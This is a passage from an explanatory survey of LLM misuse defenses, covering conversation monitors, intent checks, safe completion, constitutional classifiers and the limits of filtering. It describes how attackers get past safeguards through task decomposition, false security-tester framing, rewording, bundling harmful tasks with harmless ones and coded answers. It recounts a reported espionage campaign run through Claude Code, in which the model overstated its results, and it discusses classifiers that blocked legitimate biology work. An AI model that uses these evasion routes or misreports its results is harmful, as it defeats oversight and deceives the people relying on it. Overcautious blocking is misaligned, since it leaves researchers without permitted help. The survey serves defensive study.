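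The researchers then added a second model as a monitor. It checks each new task together with all the earlier ones for signs that the series is heading towards something harmful, so it can stop the conversation before the last piece. With carefully written instructions, the monitor had a defense success rate of 93%, better than the reasoning model o3-mini in the same role. It also cost 90% less and responded in half the time. Mixing unrelated tasks into the series, which an attacker might do to hide the pattern, did not make the monitor much less effective.

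A detection rate of 93% is promising, but a monitor for a popular chatbot also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and that the monitor catches 93% of those but also flags 5% of the innocent ones. For every 10,000 conversations, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 540 would be genuine. If it flagged just 0.1% of innocent conversations, about one alarm in 12 would be genuine. The company could have staff review alarms at that lower rate, but at 5% it would mostly be interrupting students, novelists and engineers.

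Long conversations are also harder to monitor. An innocent user who asks many questions about chemistry or network security builds up a record that could look suspicious, and each new message gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. A monitor that judges a conversation 50 times needs a much lower error rate per check than one that judges it once.

An attacker can also avoid a conversation monitor by starting a new chat for each piece. For *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues created difficult, dangerous questions that leading models consistently refused and weaker open-weight models could not answer. They found that an attacker could make real progress on these questions by sending small, innocent-looking requests independently of each other. They recommend stateful defenses, which judge new requests against a record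 of the user's earlier ones.

Companies have started to build such systems. Anthropic's *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025) describes one in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries, so that reviewers can notice harm that appears only in the overall pattern. The post's example is a click farm, where each click on an advertisement is ordinary and the fraud lies in the number of clicks. But a company can do this only with its own records, so it would miss most of the work in the attack that Jones and colleagues studied, where the harmful part takes place on a model the attacker runs privately. An attacker who uses several accounts is also harder to follow, unless the company can connect the accounts or verify who owns them.

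### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used decomposition in a real operation. In its report, *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says the group succeeded in a small number of cases.

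The operators built a system that gave Claude Code small technical tasks, each of which looked routine without the others. They also told the model that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity company and was carrying out defensive tests. Because companies do pay security testers to attempt break-ins on their networks, this claim gave the model an innocent reason for the many steps of a break-in that look suspicious even in isolation. Splitting the work kept the model from seeing evidence that the claim was false.

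Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed the operation.

The company noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Account monitoring therefore detected activity that the model had failed to refuse, but only after the group had broken into some organizations.

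Several outside experts doubted parts of this account, as Goodin (2025) reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much cooperation from a model when other users get refusals and nonsense. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. Other security professionals complained that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Anthropic had also first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

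The share of work done by AI is the weakest of Anthropic's figures, because it depends heavily on what counts as work. An automated scan may involve thousands of operations, while choosing the target is one decision that matters more. Nobody outside the company can tell how Anthropic weighed the two without the underlying records.

The experiments on decomposition partly answer Tentler's objection. GPT-4o accepted most tasks once they were split up, so it is plausible that Claude Code accepted pieces of a task it would have refused as a whole. The experiments do not show that an agent could complete the pieces reliably against real networks, which Tentler also doubted. The small number of successful break-ins and Anthropic's own description of false results suggest that it often could not.

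## Checking the user's intent before answering

An intent check defends against reframed requests. Before the model answers, it or a second model infers the purpose of the request. If a customer asks a restaurant's assistant for its instructions in French, and those instructions contain a secret recipe, the check should conclude that the customer may be after the recipe, and the assistant can then refuse.

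### From a reminder to a stated purpose

The method grew out of a simpler one. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposed surrounding the user's message with text that tells the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. This requires no training and no access to the model's parameters. Researchers still compare new defenses against it, as in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026).

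A reminder does not tell the model what is wrong with a particular request. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, had the model work that out first, in two stages:

1. The model reads the request and states its essential purpose, with attention to safety, ethics and the law.
2. The model receives a second instruction, to keep that purpose in mind and give an answer that follows its safety policy.

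With M for the model, the procedure is

purpose = M(instruction 1, request)

answer = M(instruction 1, request, purpose, instruction 2)

The method only adds a plain description next to the original request, so any jailbreak is still in the text when the model writes its answer. The instructions don't spell out the policy because the researchers found that doing so raised the cost and helped little.

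They tested eight models of the time against up to five kinds of jailbreak. The table gives average attack success rates for some of them:

| Model | No defense | Self-reminder | Intention Analysis | Seconds per request, before and after adding Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 2.9% | 10.2 → 17.3 |
| MPT 30B | 70.0% | 51.3% | 8.3% | 141.5 → 223.0 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 60.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 168.0 → 198.0 |
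| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 7.4 → 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 6.1 → 8.3 |
| Average of all eight | 50.6% | 22.3% | 2.4% | 47.3 → 64.7 |

These figures are now dated. They are also imprecise, because the researchers graded most answers by searching for refusal phrases. The defense also made some models less helpful. In a test that compares answers to ordinary requests, Llama 3's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek's from 86.4% to 78.6%.

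In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated purposes with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. Correct purposes gave better protection, but even when every purpose was wrong, fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks in that test succeeded, far below the undefended rate. A good part of the protection must therefore have come from the extra step and the second instruction, which is in effect an elaborate reminder, rather than from stating the purpose correctly.

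Identifying the purpose of a request correctly did not guarantee a safe answer. Among models that did so almost every time, the share of harmful final answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna 7B to 19.3% for MPT 30B. Better recognition will not fix a model that identifies the harm and then helps anyway, because that model has competing objectives.

An attacker can also target the check. A jailbreak that tells the model to ignore earlier instructions may cancel the instruction to analyze the request. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) reports that, in tests on Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, Intention Analysis did poorly against two families of complex jailbreaks for this reason.

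### Training the habit into the model

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state the purpose of every request instead of relying on an instruction. Their method, Intent-FT, has four steps:

1. Collect 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with the plain harmful request that it disguises.
2. Give each pair to a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, which explains how the disguised version leads to the plain one and then writes a safe reply.
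3. Have the teacher write a purpose and a helpful reply for each of 500 harmless requests.
4. Train the target model on all 600 examples, with special markers around each purpose.

In use, software adds the opening marker after the user's message, so the model has to begin with the purpose. The purposes in the training data do not label requests as safe or harmful, because the researchers feared that a model would sometimes mislabel a harmless request and refuse it.

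They tested 100 harmful requests and counted only answers that a grader gave the maximum score for harm, 10 out of 10. This table shows the results for an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request:

| Model | No defense | Self-reminder | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 48% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 97% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 74% | 60% | 40% |

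Intention Analysis, which had looked almost perfect in 2024, failed for most requests on two of the three models when an attacker could keep adjusting the wording. Intent-FT did better but still let many attacks through. Its highest attack success rate was 49%, on Qwen, against an automated search limited to 200 attempts.

To measure over-refusal, Yeo and colleagues used 250 harmless requests from the XSTest benchmark that contain alarming words. One asks how to "smash" an exam, meaning to do well in it. Intent-FT interpreted this correctly, while other defenses refused or took it as a request for help with cheating. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of the harmless requests after Intent-FT training, whereas Intention Analysis increased refusals.

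The effects on other abilities were mostly small, though Llama lost 4.8 percentage points on a set of school science questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 mini lost 1.3 points with Intent-FT but 34.1 points with a self-reminder, so even a few sentences of safety text can greatly reduce a model's performance on other tasks.

The study also helps explain the puzzle of the meaningless purposes. The researchers took jailbreaks that had succeeded on the untrained models and added the purposes that the trained models had written for them. The attacks almost stopped working on GPT-4.1 mini, worked much less often on Llama, and weakened least on Qwen. A correct purpose can therefore help even without the training, provided that the model is inclined to refuse once it has one.

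Intent-FT is weaker against attackers who can edit the model's parameters. Removing the refusal direction from a model trained with Intent-FT had less effect than usual, but a more forceful edit still made the model give many harmful answers. That edit also damaged the model, lowering Llama's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 70.3% to 60.7%.

### Testing the purpose without the disguise

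Both methods leave the jailbreak in view while the model answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, separate the two. SAID stands for Safety-Aware Intent Defense, and it uses the target model without retraining it:

1. The model condenses the request into one or more short purposes. It processes requests of more than 500 tokens in segments, in case the harmful goal is spread across them.
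2. Software sends each purpose back to the model as a new request, after a short neutral phrase chosen in advance, and searches the reply for signs of refusal.
3. If the model refuses any of the purposes, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model answers the original request.

This lets the model's refusal training act on the short, direct inputs it covers best. The next table compares the method with Intention Analysis on two models from 2023. Harm and usefulness are scored from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the time per token relative to the undefended model.

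| Model | Defense | Harm under six jailbreaks | Usefulness on ordinary requests | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 1.55 | 4.06 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | Intention Analysis | 1.00 | 2.41 | 2.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | SAID | 1.03 | 4.00 | 1.04 |
| Guanaco 13B | None | 4.16 | 3.66 | 1.00 |
| Guanaco 13B | Intention Analysis | 2.26 | 3.28 | 2.40 |
| Guanaco 13B | SAID | 1.27 | 3.39 | 1.24 |

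On Llama 2, Intention Analysis removed nearly all the harm but made the model much less useful, probably because it refused or hedged on ordinary requests. SAID gave almost the same protection with little loss of usefulness. On two Vicuna models, its relative times per token were 1.32 and 1.34. These figures don't measure the wait before an answer starts, and SAID has to finish at least two rounds of checking before it answers.

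The rule that one refusal is enough makes sense against an attacker who hides one bad task among several good ones, but it also makes wrongful refusals more likely. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless purposes, and its errors are independent, a harmless request with five purposes has a 4.9% chance of refusal (1 − 0.99^5). SAID also depends heavily on the summary. If the summary leaves out the harmful part or keeps the disguise, the probe may not trigger a refusal, and the jailbreak then reaches the model with no further protection.

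### A second model as the analyzer

A company can instead give the check to a separate model that has no task of its own to complete. If it runs alongside the main model, ordinary users wait hardly any longer, though the company pays for the extra computing. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, put such an analyzer in front of GPT-4.1 mini and had it block requests with a malicious purpose. They used two automated attacks that learn from each failure, and four sets of harmful requests. The table gives the range of success rates across the four sets:

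| Attack | No defense | Self-reminder | Intent analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a single message | 85–90% | 20–40% | 48–65% |
| Conversation over several turns | 77–98% | 77–84% | 60–78% |

The analyzer helped against both attacks but didn't fully stop either one. A plain reminder worked better than the analyzer against single messages but had little effect on most of the conversations. The attack success rates come from the attack programs' own graders, which may count some useless answers as successes.

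Attackers also learn from each refusal that their wording failed. Zhao, Peng and colleagues therefore propose answering refused requests with a harmless decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that the attacker's automated search stops early. This cut attack success rates sharply, but an innocent user whose request was refused by mistake would receive a fake answer and might believe it.

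### Deliberative alignment

A reasoning model can consider a request's purpose while it reasons, before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models. The models learn the text of safety rules and practice reasoning about those rules before they answer. This goes further than an intent check, because the rules may make other things relevant besides the purpose. A model might decide, for example, that the user wants a hateful text translated and that the rules allow it.

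Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, set out a common version of the training:

1. A strong reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another model scores the results, and developers discard the poor ones.
3. Developers remove the rules from the examples and train the target model on what is left, so that it learns to apply the rules without seeing them.
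4. Reinforcement learning often follows.

According to OpenAI's paper on the method, o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing the jailbreaks in StrongREJECT and at answering the harmless requests in XSTest. Improving both is harder than improving one by worsening the other, and this result is the best argument for having a model reason about rules instead of memorizing refusals. But early o1 models still answered most harmful requests phrased in the past tense, often after noting the possible harm.

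The evidence from small models is also mixed. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six models with up to 14 billion parameters on reasoning from seven teacher models. All six students learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, and larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students. Learning from a poor teacher with 1.5 billion parameters did lasting damage to the 14-billion-parameter student, which lost 48% to 57% of its general ability.

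When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try drew safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers resembled what the student model would have written before the training, both in their word probabilities and in the model's activations. The training seems to have added new reasoning without fully replacing the old behavior. Choosing the answer least like the old model's from each set of eight reduced attack success by 28.2% to 35.4% on three benchmarks. This method requires generating eight answers for every request, and scores fell by 7.6% on tests of mathematics and 11.4% on tests of general knowledge.

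### When the wording leaves no sign

All these checks assume that the text contains evidence of its purpose. Someone who wraps a harmful request in a long story usually leaves the request inside, where a careful reader can find it. But if a malicious user sends the same short question that a student would send, there may be nothing to find. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of malice after reading = odds before reading × P(wording | malicious user) / P(wording | innocent user)

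If users with harmful and harmless intent are equally likely to choose a given wording, reading the request doesn't change the estimated probability that the user intends harm. A more capable model can't solve this, because the missing information is not in the text.

In *Friend or Foe*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) made small grammatical changes that turned harmful requests into what looked like general questions, without adding a story or a role. The changes raised success rates by more than 60 percentage points on each of five models. Claude Sonnet 4, which had refused almost every direct request, answered up to 70% of the reworded ones.

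The researchers then asked four models whether the user wanted to carry out the harmful act, learn about the subject, or defend against it. The models chose the harmful act at least 99% of the time for the direct requests, and learning about the subject 94% to 99% of the time for the reworded ones.

Ding and colleagues call this reading a misinterpretation, and for their own prompts it was, since they knew where the prompts came from. But the same reading may well be right about the public, because most people who ask how a crime works are not planning to commit it.

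The table shows how often the reworded requests succeeded under different defenses. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that Qwen refused.

| Defense | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 72% | 78% | 4% |
| Self-reminder | 82% | 18% | 66% | – |
| Intention Analysis | 64% | 26% | 6% | – |
| Instruction to look for harmful intent behind any phrasing | 55% | 16% | 12% | 16% |
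| Instruction to withhold details that could be misused | 40% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| Training on examples with stated purposes | 25% | – | – | 25% |

Intention Analysis still stopped most of these requests on DeepSeek-R1, surprisingly, since the same model had classified 98% of the reworded requests in the multiple-choice test as general questions. The most likely explanation is that an instruction to look for bad intent makes a model more cautious about the whole subject, so it stops some malicious users but also innocent people who ask the same thing. On Qwen, where the researchers measured over-refusal, the two defenses that checked for a harmful purpose also caused the most refusals of harmless requests.

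### A theorem about hidden intent

Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, give a mathematical account of another way to hide a purpose, which is to mix one harmful task with harmless ones. Their model has a collection of n tasks, and εᵢ is the estimated probability that task i is harmful. Before reading a request, the check assumes that the user could want any task in the collection, so its estimate of harmful intent is the average

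ρ = (1/n) Σ εᵢ

A request bundles k of these tasks. After reading it, the check assumes that the user wants one of the k, each with equal probability, so its new estimate r is the average of εᵢ over the bundle. The intent is perfectly hidden if r = ρ, because reading the request then leaves the estimate unchanged.

Suppose a request for the restaurant's secret recipe has an ε of 0.9 and three other kitchen questions have 0.1 each (the numbers are invented). The average of the four is 0.3. If the whole collection also averages 0.3, the recipe request is perfectly hidden, although it is still there in full.

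Deciding whether a bundle below a given size can match ρ exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. But real filters accept anything below a threshold, and the researchers prove that a simple procedure always finds the smallest bundle that passes. Such a bundle always exists if the threshold is at least ρ. The difficulty of exact matching therefore doesn't protect a defender.

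This result applies to real checks only as far as its assumptions hold, and the weakest assumption is the averaging. It treats a user who sends four tasks as wanting only one. The user presumably wants all four, so a check should test whether any of them is harmful. If the estimates are independent, that probability in the sauce example is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.93, which is higher than for the recipe request alone. By that measure, adding tasks makes a request more suspicious. SAID similarly refuses if any purpose fails, although it first has to separate tasks that the attacker has combined in a single text.

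The result also depends on how common harmful requests are. Tian and Tandon assumed that 10% of tasks were harmful, and hiding a typical harmful request perfectly then took the equivalent of about nine harmless ones. If only 1 task in 10,000 were harmful, it would take at least 150, by the same formula and their average estimates. Perfect hiding would then be infeasible, but a filter with a lenient threshold would still be easy to pass.

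Their experiments measured the refusal training of small models. They do not show how often an intent check would have caught the same requests, because every request went straight to the model without a filter. Qwen3 4B complied with 3% of 100 harmful requests when asked directly. When the requests were bundled with harmless tasks, at least one of up to 101 attempts succeeded for 96% of them, though most attempts still failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer's score for carrying out the harmful task fell from 0.105 for direct requests to 0.076 for the largest bundles.

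### How many flags are correct

The rarity of malicious requests helps a check in that model, but in practice it can make most flags wrong, as with conversation monitors. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a check flags 95% of malicious requests and 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would raise 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of its flags would be correct.

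For half its flags to be correct, the check could flag only about 1 innocent request in 10,500. A benchmark with a few hundred harmless prompts can't measure a rate that low. XSTest's harmless prompts are also written to resemble harmful ones, so a model that refuses 16% of them would not necessarily refuse 16% of ordinary requests.

A check that is usually wrong can still be worth having if the harm is great enough. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is malicious, H the harm that a refusal prevents when it is, and C the cost of refusing an innocent user. Refusing is justified when

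p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the example, H must be more than about 105 times C (9,999 / 95). Help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people easily meets that condition, while an insult or a sauce recipe does not. This is a reason to apply strict intent checks to a few very dangerous subjects and looser ones to everything else.

### Asking a question or answering in part

Defenders can reply that the model doesn't have to refuse a flagged request. It could ask what the user needs, or give a general answer without the dangerous details. OpenAI trains its newer models to do something similar, which it calls safe completion. Both options lower C. If a limited answer inconveniences an innocent user a tenth as much as a refusal and prevents the same harm, H needs to be only about 10.5 times C.

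The results from Ding and colleagues partly support this reply. On Qwen, telling the model to withhold dangerous details caused half as many refusals of harmless requests as telling it to look for harmful intent, and it stopped more of the reworded attacks. On GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, it stopped far fewer attacks than the instruction to look for harmful intent. To give a safe partial answer, a model has to judge which details are dangerous, and these models were often poor at that.

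A malicious user can lie when asked about their intent, so asking works best when the answer that suits the innocent purpose is also safe to give to a liar. If a customer asks what is in the secret sauce, the assistant can ask whether they have an allergy and then list the allergens without the quantities. A customer who invents an allergy still learns only the allergens. For some tasks, such as repairing a security flaw, no useful answer is safe to give to a liar.

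## Screening answers and verifying users

Checking intent means guessing why someone is asking. Developers can rely less on that guess if they judge an answer by what it would let a reader do, or if they verify who the user is.

### Rewarding a safe answer

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister. OpenAI had trained o3 to either comply or refuse, so a small change in apparent purpose turned a full answer into a refusal.

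The company's alternative, safe completion, builds on deliberative alignment and went into GPT-5 in August 2025. In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A serious breach of the rules gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline breach gets a score between 0 and 1. An answer can earn credit for helpfulness by doing the task or by offering a useful substitute.

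Suppose a customer who mentions an allergy asks for the restaurant's secret sauce recipe (the scores here are invented). The full recipe scores 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a list of allergens without quantities scores 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A recipe with one quantity missing scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is more than the bare refusal. The method therefore depends on giving partial leaks a low enough safety score.

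OpenAI also changed the rules behind the safety score. Its policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions, but now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can therefore answer a question about how car thieves work with an overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters in one case, when a user announces a plan to hurt someone. The model should then refuse even information the policy would otherwise allow.

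Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT traffic. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. The controlled comparison also showed an improvement on dual-use prompts, so the new training probably accounts for some of the difference.

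The remaining failures were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two versions in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, but the one with the new training was more helpful.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time.

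The automated helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so a model that learned to explain its refusals was almost certain to score higher. The prompts also came from ordinary use, and the results don't show how well the training works against someone who keeps trying new jailbreaks. In later work, *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's activations to add explanations and constructive alternatives to its refusals without changing which requests it refuses.

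### Written rules and synthetic examples

With safe completion, the model that a jailbreak targets is also the one that judges what is safe to say. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put separate classifiers around the model instead. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with buying or purifying controlled chemicals. The researchers then turned the rules into training data:

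1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automated tools translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has descriptions of known techniques invents further attacks, including long conversations.
4. The researchers train the classifiers on the results and on a large pool of ordinary, harmless text.

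The second step directly addresses mismatched generalization by putting the same payload into many framings. Including harmless categories trains the classifiers not to block a whole subject.

One classifier screened the prompt. The other estimated, after each token of the answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off, but the user could still read everything before that point.

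Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success resulted from an engineering fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

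That early version refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then trained a second version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals in normal use by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the second version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Its refusal rate was tolerable, but the best evidence of resistance to determined people came from the early version. Anthropic has since replaced both.

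### Reading the prompt and answer together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through innocent material, or get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only next to the prompt. Such tricks made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

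The new design replaces the prompt filter with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. Suppose a customer gets the restaurant's assistant to use flower names for the sauce's ingredients. The answer alone looks like a note about flowers, but a classifier that also sees the request can identify what the names stand for.

This protection made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run, so the researchers looked for savings. They first put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. The cheap one can be oversensitive, because its flag only triggers a second look. They then replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model has already computed:

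score at token t = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ stands for the activations at that token, w and b are learned during training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that, for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

A single word could easily raise a probe's score too much, so the researchers averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens during training. A harmful answer can also start with the same harmless opening as a safe one. If training labeled every token of the harmful answer as harmful, the probe would learn to flag that opening. The researchers instead gave most of the weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

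The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system uses a weighted average of their scores when the probe finds an exchange suspicious. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons:

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Classifier cost, relative to the first design | Share of normal queries refused |
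|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the first design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the last one would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours. Experts outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

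### From a refusal rate to blocked conversations

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% in the first paper. Most of that drop did not come from the new architecture, since the rebuilt first design refused only 0.073% of queries.

A conversation usually contains several queries. If each of ten queries had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 4,990 conversations per million would have at least one blocked query. The real number is probably lower, because blocked queries tend to occur in the same conversations.

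The average also doesn't show which users get blocked. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from a professional biologist and all the flags fall on those queries. Half of the biologists' queries would then be blocked, although the overall rate would still be 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They didn't report how many of the 500 flags were correct, but malicious requests are so rare that many were probably mistakes.

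### What screening the answer can catch

An answer classifier has to recognize only the dangerous instructions, even if a past-tense question, a poem and a half-finished form can all elicit them. Chua and colleagues measured signs of harm that some jailbreaks had suppressed and found that they came back once the model was writing, which also supports screening answers. Screening answers can also avoid blocking harmless requests that sound alarming. For example, a novelist's scene about a poisoner can pass as long as it contains no usable method.

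Screening answers fails against decomposition when each answer is harmless by itself, so the developer then needs to monitor the whole conversation or account. Dual-use work is even harder to screen, because a repaired program is the same whether a defender or an attacker asked for it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers.

Classifiers also cover only what their rules list. Anthropic's cover a few very dangerous subjects, and its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompts, which it publishes itself. A restaurant that hid a recipe in its assistant's instructions would need its own filter to protect it.

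*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers can get past many published defenses by adapting to them.

### Whether a filter can be complete

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter that judges the meaning of a model's output can catch everything. A user can ask a capable model to disguise its answer by a rule that the user knows how to reverse, so almost any innocent-looking text could hide a forbidden answer. They also show that the filter's problem can be undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right verdict in every case. For example, no algorithm can determine for every possible program what it will do when it runs. Finally, a user can split a forbidden request into permitted ones and combine the answers. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and manage the risk with methods from that field.

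Ball and colleagues (2025) reach a related result about computing power in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. A filter has to use much less computing power than the model it protects, so an attacker could lock a request inside a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter cannot. Under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, they show that filters on prompts and on answers both face this kind of computational barrier.

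These arguments rule out a guarantee of perfect filtering, but they can't be used to predict how often a filter will fail on real traffic, because they cover every possible case without measuring how common the bad ones are. A filter can also reject whatever it can't interpret. That would stop many coded messages, but it would also block harmless puzzles, unfamiliar file formats and perhaps rare languages.

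The strength of these arguments also depends on what information the filter has. Glukhov and colleagues' point about disguised answers is strongest when the filter's input leaves out how the user set up the disguise, but an exchange classifier's input often includes it. Ball and colleagues analyze filters that run outside the model, without access to its internals. A probe uses the model's activations, so if the model has to solve the puzzle to answer, some trace of the solution may be available to the probe. It is an open question whether a simple probe would recognize that trace.

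Guillaud's essay *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »* (2026), which draws on reporting by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel, warns that systems that are good at refusing harm would also be good at suppressing ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules. Sharma and colleagues count it as a strength of Anthropic's method that developers can retarget a classifier by editing its constitution, but a government could edit the constitution to block criticism.

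### Blocked biologists

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Opus 5 answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone else by weeks or months.

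In August, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom. The company said the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests but didn't report how many it missed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing dangerous requests more accurately and how much from a looser threshold.

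Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Some of this work is dangerous. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the researchers who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom.

A model's restrictions can block people responding to an emergency and still let attackers through. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't report how long the block lasted or whether it slowed the response, so the harm is hard to judge. It also reports that Cisco's researchers tested 15 models from five companies, and their attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model.

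### Verifying the user

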